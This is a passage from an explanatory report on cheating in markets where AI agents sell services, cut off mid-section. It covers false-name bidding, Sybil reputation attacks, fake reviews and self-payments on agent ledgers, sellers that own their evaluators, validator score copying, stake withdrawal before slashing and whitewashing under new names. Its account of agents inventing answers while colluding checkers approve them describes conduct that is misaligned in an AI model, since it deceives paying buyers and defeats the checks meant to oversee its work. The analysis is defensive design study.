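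payment = (the others' best total without this bidder) − (the others' total in the chosen allocation).

If every bidder has only one identity, nobody can do better than to bid what the machines are really worth to them.

One buyer values the pair at 100 and a second values it at 80. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays 80, because the second would have won if the first had not bid.

Now the second buyer opens two accounts, and each bids 90 for a different machine. Together they bid 180, so they win. Without the first account, the others' winning bids would total 100, because the first buyer would get the pair. With it, they total 90, which is the other account's bid. The first account therefore pays 100 − 90 = 10, and so does the other. The second buyer gets the pair for 20 and gains 60, whereas honest bidding would have gained it nothing. The seller's revenue falls from 80 to 20,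 and the machines go to the buyer who values them less.

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara analysed this tactic, called *false-name bidding*, in a 2004 paper on fraud in internet auctions. Both accounts pay in full, so the market has no grounds to slash their stakes. But the tactic can backfire. If a third buyer had bid 85 for the first machine alone, the two accounts would have paid 85 and 10, a total of 95 for a pair worth 80.

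*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder cannot gain from using false names in a VCG auction if the combined valuation of the other bidders is *submodular*, meaning that an extra machine is never worth more to someone who already has others. The first buyer's valuation fails this condition because one machine is worth nothing to it and the second adds 100. If it had valued each machine at 50, the second buyer would have paid 50 under each false name, or 100 in total. The tactic is therefore a danger mainly where buyers need several items together, such as many machines for one computation.

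### Auctions that resist false names

An auction is *false-name-proof* if no bidder can gain by using extra identities. One way to achieve this is to sell the two machines only as a pair, at the second-highest bid, so that only one account can win. But the two bids of 90 might have come from two real customers who each needed one machine. The pair auction would give both machines to the buyer who bid 100, even though the two customers together valued them at 180.

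Fixed prices also remove the gain from using false names, but they can lose sales too. At 60 per machine, the pair costs 120, so a buyer who values it at 100 would buy nothing.

No auction can avoid such losses in every case. Suppose an auction always gives the machines to whoever values them most, never charges more than the bid, pays losers nothing and gives nobody a reason to bid below their true value. If two real customers each bid 90 for one machine, they beat a bid of 100 for the pair. Each could have won with a bid of just over 10, so charging either of them more than that would give that customer a reason to bid lower. The auction can therefore charge them only about 20 in total. It must charge the same to one buyer who places both bids from two accounts, and that buyer gets the pair for about 20 even though someone else values it more.

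*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies a stronger tactic, in which a bidder withdraws some of its false names after seeing the result. Suppose a buyer values one machine at 80 and has no use for the other. An honest bid of 80 would lose to the bid of 100. If the buyer instead uses two accounts to bid 90 on each machine, it wins both, withdraws one account and keeps the machine it wants for 10. Slashing can help here because withdrawing a winning bid breaks a commitment, but the penalty would have to be more than 70 to remove the gain.

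### Why duplicates can copy a good reputation

A reputation system turns a record of who rated whom into a score for each account. It is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on which accounts gave them. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric system is Sybil-proof but that some asymmetric ones are. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) uses this result to compare existing designs.

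An attacker can copy the whole market. Say the best seller has forty good ratings from buyers, who have ratings from other sellers. The owner of a badly rated seller opens one new account for every participant and has these accounts rate one another in the same pattern. The copy of the best seller then has the same position among the fakes as the original has in the real market. A symmetric system must give the two the same score, however it weighs the ratings, so the owner moves from the bottom of the ranking to joint first place.

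Asymmetric systems measure trust from a particular starting point. If a buyer trusts a friend's agent with up to 50, and that agent trusts a seller with up to 30, the buyer can trust the seller with up to 30, the smaller of the two limits. The seller could open a thousand accounts that trust one another with millions, but any trust from the buyer would still have to pass through the link of 30. *AgentValve* (2026) applies this idea to payments by agents, so that duplicates cannot raise the total that honest agents are willing to risk on them.

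Prost lists EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, as not Sybil-proof, even though it starts from a set of trusted peers. EigenTrust repeatedly passes trust from account to account, so a group that rates only its own members can keep trust circulating among them.

These systems also shut out honest newcomers who have no link to the accounts a buyer trusts. If the market chooses one set of trusted accounts for everyone, it brings back something like the central authority in Douceur's argument.

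Prost's design ranks authors by the weakest of several signals, so a cheat has to fake all of them. In simulations, networks of fake identities lost rank, but the rankings also became less accurate for honest accounts. Participants also stake reputation on their assessments of one another, but the simulations rarely settled a criticism because the evidence was seldom available. A market that wanted to slash stakes for false reviews would face the same problem, since it would have to prove that a customer was not satisfied.

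### Linked reviewers on ERC-8004

The reputation registry of ERC-8004, the draft standard for agent identities, stops owners from rating their own agents. An owner can get around this by rating from another wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that a typical rating cost $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

If an agent has n ratings that average m, the number of extra ratings of 100 it needs to reach an average of t is

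n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with 50 ratings that average 80 would need 50 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which would cost about 14 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one more rating.

The contract also accepts ratings far outside the range of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent that attack, but a principal with enough accounts could still outvote the real customers.

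Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's account and linking accounts with the same original funder. They also looked for evidence that each reviewer had paid the agent they reviewed or given it a task.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers linked by a common funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from linked reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
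| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The first three rows do not reliably measure common ownership, because two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange can share a funder. The method also links reviewers to one another, not to the agents they rate, so it does not show how many owners praise their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain, removing the linked feedback raised the typical score by 9 points among agents that had other feedback, whereas removing self-promotion would lower it. On Ethereum, removing the linked feedback lowered the typical score by 11 points.

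The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers who shared a funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on the chain, and 73% of these were scores of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 then did nothing more. An automated rating service might explain the first case, but independent customers are unlikely to have produced either pattern.

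### Paying oneself

Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 accept feedback only if the reviewer can point to a real payment or task. This would make fake reviews more expensive only if fake payments were expensive, and on x402 they have cost almost nothing.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced where the payers got their money and where it went afterwards. They classed a payment as fictitious only if an account paid itself or the money never left a closed group of accounts, which was true of 21.2% of the payments and 54.1% of their value. Another 63.8% of the payments stayed within groups that had a common funder or suspiciously similar addresses. The remaining 15.0% went to someone outside any group the payer belonged to.

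The 21.2% figure is the soundest measurement of self-dealing so far, because the ledger shows that the money stayed in the wallet that sent it. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, almost all the self-payments in the data, and stopped within two seconds of one another.

The 63.8% is harder to interpret because a company that manages wallets for many real customers may also fund them from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore do not claim that each group has one controller. They estimate that genuine trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million, a range so wide that the total number of payments is weak evidence of how much agents really buy.

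In the largest linked group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single account, which sent 98% of the money back to the original funder. The group gave up only $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment, because the facilitator that relayed the payments also covered the network fees. Public indexes rank services by their number of completed payments, which creates a motive for such activity, but Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent.

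No one breaks a promise by making these payments. The payer signs, the recipient gets the money, and both could attach the payment to a good review.

### When the seller owns the judges

An evaluator's approval is weak evidence if the evaluator may work for the seller. Under ERC-8183, one principal can be the client, the provider and the evaluator of the same job. The principal puts 100 into escrow, approves its own work and gets the 100 back, minus network fees. Its agent then has a completed job on its record, with a payment and a favourable verdict.

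Captured evaluators do more harm when the client is a stranger. In the running example, suppose three staked checkers vote on whether an answer is false, and the seller's owner secretly controls two of them. Those two approve an invented answer, so the seller collects its 100 and keeps its stake. As with two colluders in AgentCity, no stake, however large, can deter this. If the market also slashes checkers who disagree with the majority, it punishes the honest checker.

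No published study appears to have measured how often evaluators in agent markets belong to the sellers they judge. Bittensor, a network that pays for AI services in its own currency, provides evidence of a related problem, in which evaluators profit by skipping evaluations.

### Copied scores on Bittensor

Bittensor's "miners" do the work, and its validators score them. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) explains that the network combines the scores into a median weighted by stake. The network ignores the part of any score above this median and pays validators more for scores that agree with the median. The design is intended to resist collusion among validators who hold up to half of the stake.

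Because the scores were public, a validator could skip the evaluation, calculate the median of the others' scores and submit that. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes divide 100 points between two miners as 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60. The median is 50–50. The first validator's 60 counts only as 50, so that validator gets credit for 90 points. A copier that submits 50–50 gets credit for all 100. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers used this method and earned more per unit of stake than honest validators.

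Copying is hard to define as a punishable fault. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, notes that an honest validator with a slow connection can look like a copier. A dishonest validator could also publish many different scores in advance to make everyone else appear to be copying it.

Bittensor counters this by encrypting new scores for a while, so that copiers have only old ones. Opentensor simulated this with past data from 30 of the network's separate markets and a copier that held 5% of the stake. The copier earned less than the median validator on 20 of them, but never less than 82% of the median, below which it would earn more by lending its stake to another validator and paying the usual 18% commission. Bittensor acknowledges that hiding scores does not work if the miners' performance barely changes, because the old scores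 are still accurate.

If one operator runs ten validators that all copy the same evaluation, they look like ten independent opinions, so a buyer who counts the validators that agree will overestimate how much checking has been done. Copying does not require duplicate identities, and they do not increase the copier's rewards, which are proportional to stake.

### What a transaction fee would have to cost

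A fee on every transaction makes fake orders unprofitable if the total fees on them exceed the profit they bring in. Suppose fifty fake orders attract thirty extra customers, each worth a profit of 20. The fake orders earn the seller 600, so a fee of just over 12 per order would remove the gain. Honest sellers, who also make 20 on each order, would lose more than half of their profit to the same fee.

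The fee can be lower if each order has less influence on the seller's reputation. If the fifty orders attracted only five extra customers, a fee of just over 2 would be enough. If the fee is a percentage of the price, ratings must also be weighted by the amount paid. Otherwise, with a 2% fee, the seller could place fifty fake orders priced at 1 each and pay only 1 in fees.

The fee must also go to someone outside the principal's control. It deters nothing if the principal owns the facilitator that collects it, or if a facilitator covers the cost to attract business.

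The largest facilitator on Base began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, and x402 activity then had its largest sustained fall of the period Ling and colleagues studied. This would be expected if free payments had encouraged fake ones, but some of the largest groups of linked wallets shut down in the same month, so the effect of the fee is uncertain.

Fees are a poor remedy for false-name bidding. In the auction above, the fee would have to be 30 per bid to cancel the gain of 60 from using two false names. The honest winner makes only 20, so a fee that high would keep them from taking part. Selling the machines as a pair would be better here.

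### Choosing judges at random

Random selection makes it harder for a seller to have its own accounts judge its work. If the market draws three checkers from a large pool, with chances proportional to their stakes, and follows the majority, a seller's owner who holds a share s of the pool's stake controls the majority with probability 3s² − 2s³.

Assume also that the fee is in escrow, that a panel with an honest majority catches half of all invented answers, and that the market slashes the seller's whole stake when the panel catches one. If P is the overall probability that the panel catches an invented answer, the stake must be at least 80 ÷ P − 100 to deter invented answers.

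| Owner's share of the checkers' stake | Chance of controlling the panel | Stake the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 65 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 104 |
| 50% | 50% | 220 |

If the market instead gave every account an equal chance of selection, the owner could divide its stake among thousands of accounts and dominate the draw. The market also has to draw the panel after the seller has committed to an answer. Otherwise, a seller could do the work properly when strangers were judging and invent answers only when its own accounts were on the panel.

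Opentensor suggests, as future work, occasional tests with known answers to catch dishonest checkers. As with stakes, rarer tests require a larger penalty. If 1% of jobs are tests, a checker that saves 5 by approving a job without looking must lose at least 500 for failing a test. Such tests would catch a lazy checker more easily than a captured one, which could examine strangers' work carefully and approve false answers only from its owner.

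Random panels also make fake orders more expensive. A seller that orders from itself must either do the work, which costs 80, or invent an answer and risk its stake. If its owner holds 10% of the checkers' stake and the seller has 65 at stake, an invented answer costs it about 32 on average. That is more than the 12 each fake order earned in the fee example, so the market would not need a transaction fee to deter fake orders.

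But checking every order can cost too much. Three checkers who each repeated a computation that costs 80 would spend 240 to judge an answer that sells for 100. The market could check one order in ten, but the seller's required stake would then rise from 65 to about 1,550.

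## Can a cheat withdraw its stake before it is caught?

A market can slash a stake only while it still holds the money, so a cheat that withdraws first loses nothing.

### The race between detection and exit

Before a cheat loses its stake, someone has to notice the fault, prove it and send the proof to the contract that holds the stake, and the contract has to carry out the penalty. Suppose a buyer may need ten days to discover that an answer was invented and one more to prove it. The seller then has two days to object, and the ledger may take another day to process the penalty. In that case, the stake must stay locked for at least 14 days after delivery.

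Symbiotic, a service that lets networks use shared stakes as security, similarly adds up the time needed to record who has staked what, the interval between such records, any veto period and the time needed to execute the penalty. If the total is close to the length of the lock, the penalty can expire before anyone executes it.

The lock's starting point also matters. If the 14 days run from the withdrawal request and the seller can keep working in the meantime, it could ask for its stake back on day 1, invent answers on day 13 and leave with the money a day or two later. To prevent this, the market has to stop giving a seller jobs once it asks for its stake back, or count the 14 days from its last job.

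A departing Ethereum validator keeps voting while it waits in a queue. Its stake then stays locked for another 27 hours. *Part 3* of the Eth2 Book explains that this delay gives others time to report a slashable act. If the validator casts a conflicting vote just before it leaves the queue, the network has only those 27 hours to catch it, however long the validator queued. That is usually enough, since the network has found most conflicting votes within two minutes. A report in time extends the lock to about 36 days.

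### Waiting periods in use

The table shows waiting periods for four systems, based on figures from beaconcha.in (Ethereum), EigenCloud (EigenLayer), Vitwit's *Cosmos Hub* and Base's *Faster Withdrawals*.

| System | Wait | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | A queue of varying length, then 27 hours | Limits how fast stake can leave, then allows time for reports |
| EigenLayer | 14 days | Services check stakes only at intervals |
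| Cosmos Hub | 21 days | Protects against false histories signed with old keys |
| Base, with one proof | 5 days | Gives challengers time to reach Ethereum |
| Base, with two proofs | 1 day | Leaves a margin in case both proofs are wrong |

EigenLayer's wait is long because looking up a stake costs money. A service may check an operator's stake just before the operator asks to withdraw it, then keep sending work based on that figure until the next check. The lock has to cover this interval, the last task and the time needed to slash the stake. EigenLayer's *Stake Guarantee Window* explains how the developers first arrived at 17.5 days and then argued that 14 would be enough. People who restake directly from an Ethereum validator must first go through Ethereum's own exit process.

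Base is an *optimistic rollup*, a separate ledger that processes transactions cheaply and posts summaries to Ethereum. In the basic design, Ethereum accepts a summary unless someone proves it false within a *dispute window*. Anyone moving money from the rollup to Ethereum has to wait for the window to close. A false summary could let a thief empty the rollup's deposits, which may be worth far more than any stake, so the rollup delays the payout rather than relying on a stake alone to deter theft.

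The usual dispute window was seven days. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, from the rollup-rating site L2BEAT, says this length allows for an attack in which a majority of Ethereum's validators block the proof. It rejects the common belief that the length reflects the number of steps in a dispute. Its tentative timeline gives users one day to notice the attack, five days to organise a new version of Ethereum without those validators, and one day to settle the dispute. But an attacker could also delay each honest move by only five hours, which would add up to just over seven days if the honest side had 35 moves to make.

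L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowered the minimum challenge period to five days for rollups that still rely on a security council with emergency powers. This period no longer includes time for a majority attack. It allows one day for attackers bribing validators to leave out the proof, and four days for network failures. The four days are a cautious guess, eight times the 12-hour upper bound that Buterin suggested from past failures. Rollups that claim full decentralisation still need seven days.

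The rollup Arbitrum One had a window of six days and eight hours by accident, because its developers had assumed that Ethereum would add a block every 13 seconds and the interval later fell to 12. A market's lock could also end up shorter than intended if it is measured in blocks.

### False histories signed with old keys

The Cosmos Hub's 21-day unbonding period protects against a different danger, the *long-range attack*. Suppose validators who held more than two thirds of the stake in January have all withdrawn it by June. They can still use their old keys to sign a second version of the chain's history since January. Their new votes conflict with their old ones, so the fraud is easy to prove, but there is no stake left to slash. Babylon Labs, a blockchain company, says Cosmos chains adopted long unbonding periods because of such attacks.

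A computer that has followed the chain all along can ignore the second version. One that joins in June, or returns after months offline, receives two histories with valid signatures and cannot determine which came first. The remedy is a *checkpoint*, here a recent block that the computer's operator learns about from a trusted source. The computer then rejects any history without that block.

The checkpoint has to be recent enough that most of the people who could forge an alternative still have stakes to lose. Its maximum safe age is called the *weak subjectivity period*. Ethereum's exit queue helps keep this period long by limiting how quickly stake can leave. *Adding flexibility to Ethereum's exit queue* put the limit at about 5% of validators in two weeks.

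Programs called *light clients*, which follow a blockchain by checking signatures on short block summaries, apply a similar rule. A Cosmos light client rejects a new summary if the last one it trusted is older than a set *trusting period*. Cosmos' *ADR 021* explains that this period must end before the validators who signed the trusted summary can withdraw their stakes.

A proposal for Celestia, a blockchain built with Cosmos software, cuts the unbonding period from 21 days to 14 days and one hour, because the light clients that connect Celestia to other chains use a trusting period of 14 days. If a client accepted a forged summary at the last possible moment, the old unbonding period could leave as little as seven days to slash the signers, and the new one as little as one hour. *Lowering Trusting Period to 7 Days* (Nashqueue, 2025) shortened the trusting period for Celestia's own light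 nodes, partly to make faster unbonding possible.

A seller that has withdrawn its stake can still sign offers with its old key, even if the market's ledger runs on a large blockchain that sellers cannot rewrite. A buyer therefore has to check that the stake is still there and that it will stay locked for long enough. If a job takes five days and the buyer needs 14 more to detect and punish a fault, the stake must stay locked for at least 19 days from the start of the job.

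### When can a protocol punish only the attackers?

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, worked out when a blockchain can detect cheating before the cheat withdraws its stake. They studied *consistency violations*, in which honest participants accept conflicting histories. An attacker might cause such a violation in order to spend the same coins twice.

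Such an attack can hurt the attacker even without slashing. Bitcoin's inventor argued that an attacker would ruin the value of its own coins. Bitcoin's users could also change the puzzle that its specialised machines are built to solve, which would make the attacker's machines worthless. Both outcomes would also hurt honest owners of coins or machines.

Budish and colleagues call a protocol *expensive to attack in the absence of collapse* (EAAC) if it can punish attackers without this side effect. Assuming that an attack does not change prices, honest participants must always be able to recover their whole investment, and attackers must be unable to recover all of theirs after a consistency violation. The definition leaves out what the attackers steal, so an attack that costs 1 million and brings in 10 million still counts as expensive. A designer therefore also has to compare the attackers'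 loss with their gain.

Their first theorem concerns networks where messages arrive on time but honest participants can go offline without warning. If attackers hold half of the resources, no protocol that keeps processing transactions can be EAAC. The proof uses two groups with equal resources, a cheating group X and an honest group Y. X ignores Y and secretly builds its own history, as if everyone in Y were offline. The protocol has to work when people are offline, so both histories follow the rules. When X publishes its version, a newcomer cannot tell which group cheated. Any rule that punished X would also punish X in the reverse case, where X is honest and Y is the cheat.

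Requiring honest validators to stay online removes this problem. Budish and colleagues see Ethereum's inactivity leak as a way to enforce that requirement. Their second theorem shows that the requirement is not enough if messages can be late by an unknown amount, because attackers with a third of the stake can then escape any penalty.

In this proof, X and Z are honest groups with a third of the stake each, and the attackers, Y, hold the rest. Messages between X and Z are delayed. Y behaves normally towards each group but pretends that it has heard nothing from the other. Each group carries on without the other and confirms its own history, including Y's withdrawal of its stake. Once messages between X and Z get through, they can prove that Y signed both histories, but Y has already withdrawn and sold its stake, so even a collapse in the coin's price would not hurt it.

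The attack works only if Y can confirm its withdrawal and collect the money before X and Z hear from each other. If transactions confirm quickly, the lock has to be longer than the worst message delay. For example, if messages usually take a second but could take a week in an emergency, the lock has to be longer than a week. Validators could also exchange these messages outside the network, such as by phone.

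The third theorem shows that a protocol can be EAAC against attackers with less than two thirds of the stake, if honest validators stay online and network delays have a known limit. Budish and colleagues designed one with three rounds of voting per block instead of the usual two, so that proof of guilt reaches every honest validator before the attackers' stake unlocks. The honest validators then agree on a new starting point for the ledger that leaves out the slashed stake.

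The attackers do not lose everything. Signing two histories takes only a third of the total stake, and attackers can keep the rest out of the attack. If they hold a share ρ of all stake and ρ is at least one third, the fraction of their own stake that they can keep is

(ρ − 1/3) ÷ ρ.

Attackers with half of all stake therefore keep a third of what they own. The limit is two thirds because attackers with more stake could confirm blocks without any honest votes. A protocol could raise the limit to 80% by requiring more votes for each block, but a group with 20% of the stake could then halt the protocol.

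An agent market on a large blockchain can leave most of this to the validators, but it still needs a known limit on how long buyers take to find faults. A software buyer may discover a hidden flaw a year after the sale, and few sellers could keep a stake locked for that long.

Slashing also raises the cost of an attack. Without it, an attacker needs the stake only while the attack lasts, and holding 1 million for a day at 5% annual interest costs 137. With slashing, the attacker also puts the million itself at risk. Honest participants still give up only the interest. *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* (Gans and Gandal, 2019) describes this cost of proof of stake as illiquid financial resources.

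### What the lock costs a fast agent

In the running example, an agent makes a profit of 20 on each job and must stake 160 to take it. If the agent does 100 jobs a day and each stake stays locked for 14 days, 1,400 stakes are locked at any time. The agent therefore has 1,400 × 160 = 224,000 tied up to earn 2,000 a day.

Locking up a stake of 224,000 at 5% annual interest costs about 31 a day, or 1.5% of the profit. The interest rate would have to exceed 300% to use up the whole profit. Raising the 224,000 is much harder than paying the interest on it.

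| Length of lock | Money tied up | Interest per day at 5% | Days of profit needed to equal the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 days | 80,000 | 11 | 40 |
| 14 days | 224,000 | 31 | 112 |
| 21 days | 336,000 | 46 | 168 |

A newcomer with 1,600 can do only ten jobs every 14 days, for a profit of 200. If it adds all its profit to its stake and never runs out of customers, it needs about a year and a half to reach 100 jobs a day. With a one-day lock, it would need about 20 days.

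The agent could afford to borrow the 224,000 stake even at 40% a year, which would cost about 245 a day. But a lender who does not know the owner has no reason to trust the agent with the money, because the lender would lose it if the stake were slashed.

If the checks are independent and the seller keeps all its jobs under one account, slashing the whole stake after one proven fault could cut the requirement to about 112,000.

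### Ways to shorten the lock

Faster checks can reduce the total stake an agent ties up, even if they catch fewer faults. Suppose checks catch half of all fabrications within 14 days but only 40% within one day. With a one-day lock, the stake has to rise to 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200 per job, but the agent has only 100 jobs open at a time, so it ties up 20,000 instead of 224,000. Even if the first day's checks caught only 5% of fabrications, the total would be 160,000.

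This approach fails if a cheat knows which fabrications will be discovered only after it can withdraw its stake, and invents only those. It then has no chance of losing the stake, so no stake is large enough to deter it. A larger stake per job also means that an honest seller loses more when penalized by mistake.

A *validity proof* is a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. If the contract accepts only answers that come with one, a seller cannot pass off an invented answer as the program's output, and the contract can pay at once. Producing the proof takes extra computing, and the proof is enough only for tasks where running the right program is all the buyer needs. For example, proof that a language model translated a document does not show that the translation is good.

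Proof systems can have bugs, so Base uses two kinds. Protected hardware in an Amazon data centre re-runs the transactions and signs the result, and anyone can also supply a cryptographic proof of the result. With both, the wait is one day instead of five. If they disagree, the cryptographic proof prevails. The hardware check is cheap enough for normal use, but users have to trust the hardware and the company that runs it. According to The Defiant, the system was live by 21 May 2026.

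Escrow lowers the stake from 160 to 60 per job but, as with a single job, it saves the seller no capital unless the seller can pay for its computing later. With a 14-day lock, the seller has 196,000 of its own money tied up with or without escrow. Escrow does reduce the amount a cheat can take when it leaves.

A seller could also sell its claim to the locked stake. Companies offer rollup users a similar service, paying them immediately for a fee and waiting out the dispute window themselves. Those companies can check the rollup's transactions before they pay, but the buyer of an agent's claim might not be able to check the agent's work. A cheat that sold a claim to 160 for 150 would lose only 10 if the stake were later slashed. To keep the deterrent, a market would have to forbid such sales or rely on buyers to investigate carefully.

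### Honest agents in a hurry

An honest owner may need to leave quickly because someone has stolen a key, a supplier has shut down the agent's language model, or the coin used for staking is losing value. If the coin fell 20% during the lock, an owner with 224,000 at stake would lose 44,800, more than three weeks' profit.

Withdrawing a stake from Ethereum can take weeks. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin defends 43 day Ethereum staking exit queue* reported that 2.48 million ETH, worth about $11.3 billion, was in the exit queue. Figment's *Ethereum's Exit Queue Hits Record High* put the queue at about 45 days. With the fixed delay and the final payout, the full wait could reach 56 days, though validators keep earning rewards while in the queue. Figment links a jump in the queue in late 2025 to validators that left because of a security incident.

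The queue's defenders point out that exits are quick when few people are leaving, whereas a fixed lock delays everyone. Because the queue limits the total stake leaving, splitting a large stake across many accounts does not speed up its exit. But the limit can delay honest operators for no benefit. *Adding flexibility to Ethereum's exit queue* gives the example of an operator with 3% of all validators that wants to leave after 13 days without any exits. Its exit would be within the two-week limit, but the per-epoch limit makes it wait more than eight days. Letting unused exit capacity carry over would remove that delay.

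*EIP-8061* (D'Amato and Elowsson, 2025) proposes a simpler change that would quadruple the exit rate, so a 43-day queue would clear in about 11 days. It would also shorten the weak subjectivity period from 14 days to about 7, so computers that had been offline would need a fresh checkpoint sooner. Notes from Ethereum developers record a decision to include the change in a test version of the Glamsterdam upgrade, though whether the shorter period is safe was still an open question. On 22 October 2026, the Ethereum Foundation postponed the upgrade's activation on the Hoodi test network without setting a new date (*Protocol Announcements*, 2026).

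An agent market can make leaving easier by releasing the stake for each job separately. An agent that stops work with 224,000 locked would then get back 16,000 a day, and half of the total within a week, while each job would still be covered for the full 14 days. If an agent's key is stolen, the market could let the owner cancel it immediately with a second key kept offline. The thief could then make no new promises in the agent's name, and the stake would stay locked for the jobs the agent had already done.

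## What stops a cheat from returning under a new name?

If a stake is locked for long enough, the market can still seize it when cheating is discovered, but a principal that has lost one stake can post another under a new name. It gives up only the old name's record and the customers that record attracted. This loss can deter cheating only if buyers trust established names more than new ones.

### A game with free names

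Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every player in a large market is matched at random with a partner and chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If both cheat, each earns 0. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Cheating earns a player 1 more in that round than cooperating, whatever its partner does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat.

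After each round, a fixed share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up the past actions taken under each name. Between rounds, players can take new names at no cost, and a player who does so looks exactly like a newcomer.

If names were permanent, players could keep each other honest by cooperating with newcomers and with anyone who had behaved in the previous round, and cheating anyone who had not. A cheat would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next round. If new names are free, the cheat can avoid that loss by returning as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates.

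Players who cannot identify a cheat could, in theory, punish the whole market. If everyone agreed to cheat forever after the first offence, nobody would want to commit it. But a single mistake would then end all cooperation, and Friedman and Resnick assume that players do make mistakes, for example when a connection fails or someone presses the wrong key. In a market of 1,000 players who each make a mistake in 1% of rounds, only about one round in 23,000 would be free of mistakes. A milder rule, under which everyone cheats for a few rounds and then forgives, also fails, because a new mistake would restart the punishment almost every round.

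### Paying dues

A convention that does survive mistakes imposes dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with established players while those players cheat them. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two established players in good standing. Nobody cooperates with a player who has broken these rules, so that player has to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

The dues only have to cancel the gain from cheating, so established players collect them in some rounds and not in others. A public random draw decides which. Let q be the share of rounds with dues. A player who cheats gains 1, and with probability 1 − α it is still in the market for the next round, where it counts as a newcomer. If it meets an established player in a round with dues, it loses 2. If it meets a newcomer, it loses 1, because it could have collected dues itself if it had kept its old name. In a large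 market with few mistakes, the dues are just high enough when

(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) = 1.

If 10% of players leave after each round, q is about 0.58.

When an established player collects dues, the two players earn 1 in total instead of 2. Across the market, this wastes a share α ÷ (2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce, where α is the share of players who leave each round. The waste is 0.5% if 1% of players leave each round, 5% if 10% leave and 11% if 20% leave. Newcomers later recover part of their loss by collecting dues themselves. Over its whole stay in the market, the average player loses only about half of what it earns in one round of cooperation.

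Real markets have developed similar customs. Friedman and Resnick mention that an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, but send goods to an established buyer at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would send one back.

### Why no other convention does much better

Friedman and Resnick's main theorem is that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which players treat every newcomer as a suspect, though this seems wasteful because most newcomers have done nothing wrong. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The theorem covers large markets where mistakes are rare but do happen and fewer than 30% of players leave each round.

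The proof first shows that a better convention would have to treat newcomers well in normal times and badly only after somebody had cheated on purpose. For example, the dues could rise after a round with more offences than usual. But a large market has some mistakes in every round, and one more offence hardly changes the total. Almost every player can therefore expect newcomers to be treated the same in the next round whether or not that player cheats in this one. Such a player will stay honest only if newcomers do worse than established players in normal times too.

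The second step is to find the way of creating this difference that loses the least total payoff. If an established player cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1, so the difference grows by 3 while their combined payoff falls by only 1. If two newcomers cheat each other, both lose and no established player gains. If two established players cheat each other, the difference shrinks. Any convention that does about as well as dues must therefore work in much the same way. Starting newcomers on small deals and trusting them with larger ones later is less efficient, because nobody receives the value that the newcomers give up.

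A small market can do better if many rounds pass without a mistake, because its members can trust strangers until something goes wrong. The theorem also assumes an accurate public record, but a principal with many accounts can fill a record with false ratings.

Dues do not deter a seller who already plans to quit. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that players never know when they will leave. They also cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which sellers stay honest to the end because they can sell their names when they leave. ERC-8004 identity tokens can also be sold, but a cheat could then buy a good name instead of earning one.

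### Markets with many strangers

*Social Norms for Online Communities* (Zhang, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) models something more like a market for services. In every round, each agent requests a service from one member and receives a request from another, which it can fulfil or decline. Its reputation is a score from 0 to L. A report that it broke the rules sends the score to 0, and each round of good conduct adds 1.

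In the basic version, newcomers start with the top score, so an agent with a score of 0 could escape its punishment at once by taking a new name. Zhang and colleagues therefore relax this rule when they consider whitewashing. If newcomers started at 0, a cheat would gain nothing from a new name, but honest newcomers would face the same punishment as cheats.

Distrusting newcomers does more harm when turnover is high. Suppose L is 3, 1% of reports are wrong and everyone follows the rules. If 10% of agents leave each round and newcomers start at the top score, about 2% of agents are below it at any time, all because of wrong reports. If newcomers start at 0 instead, the figure is 29%, though it falls to 6% if turnover is only 1%. High turnover also weakens the punishment, since an agent that may soon leave has less reason to care about its future score. The policy is therefore reasonable mainly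 in markets whose sellers stay for years.

### Eight jobs without profit

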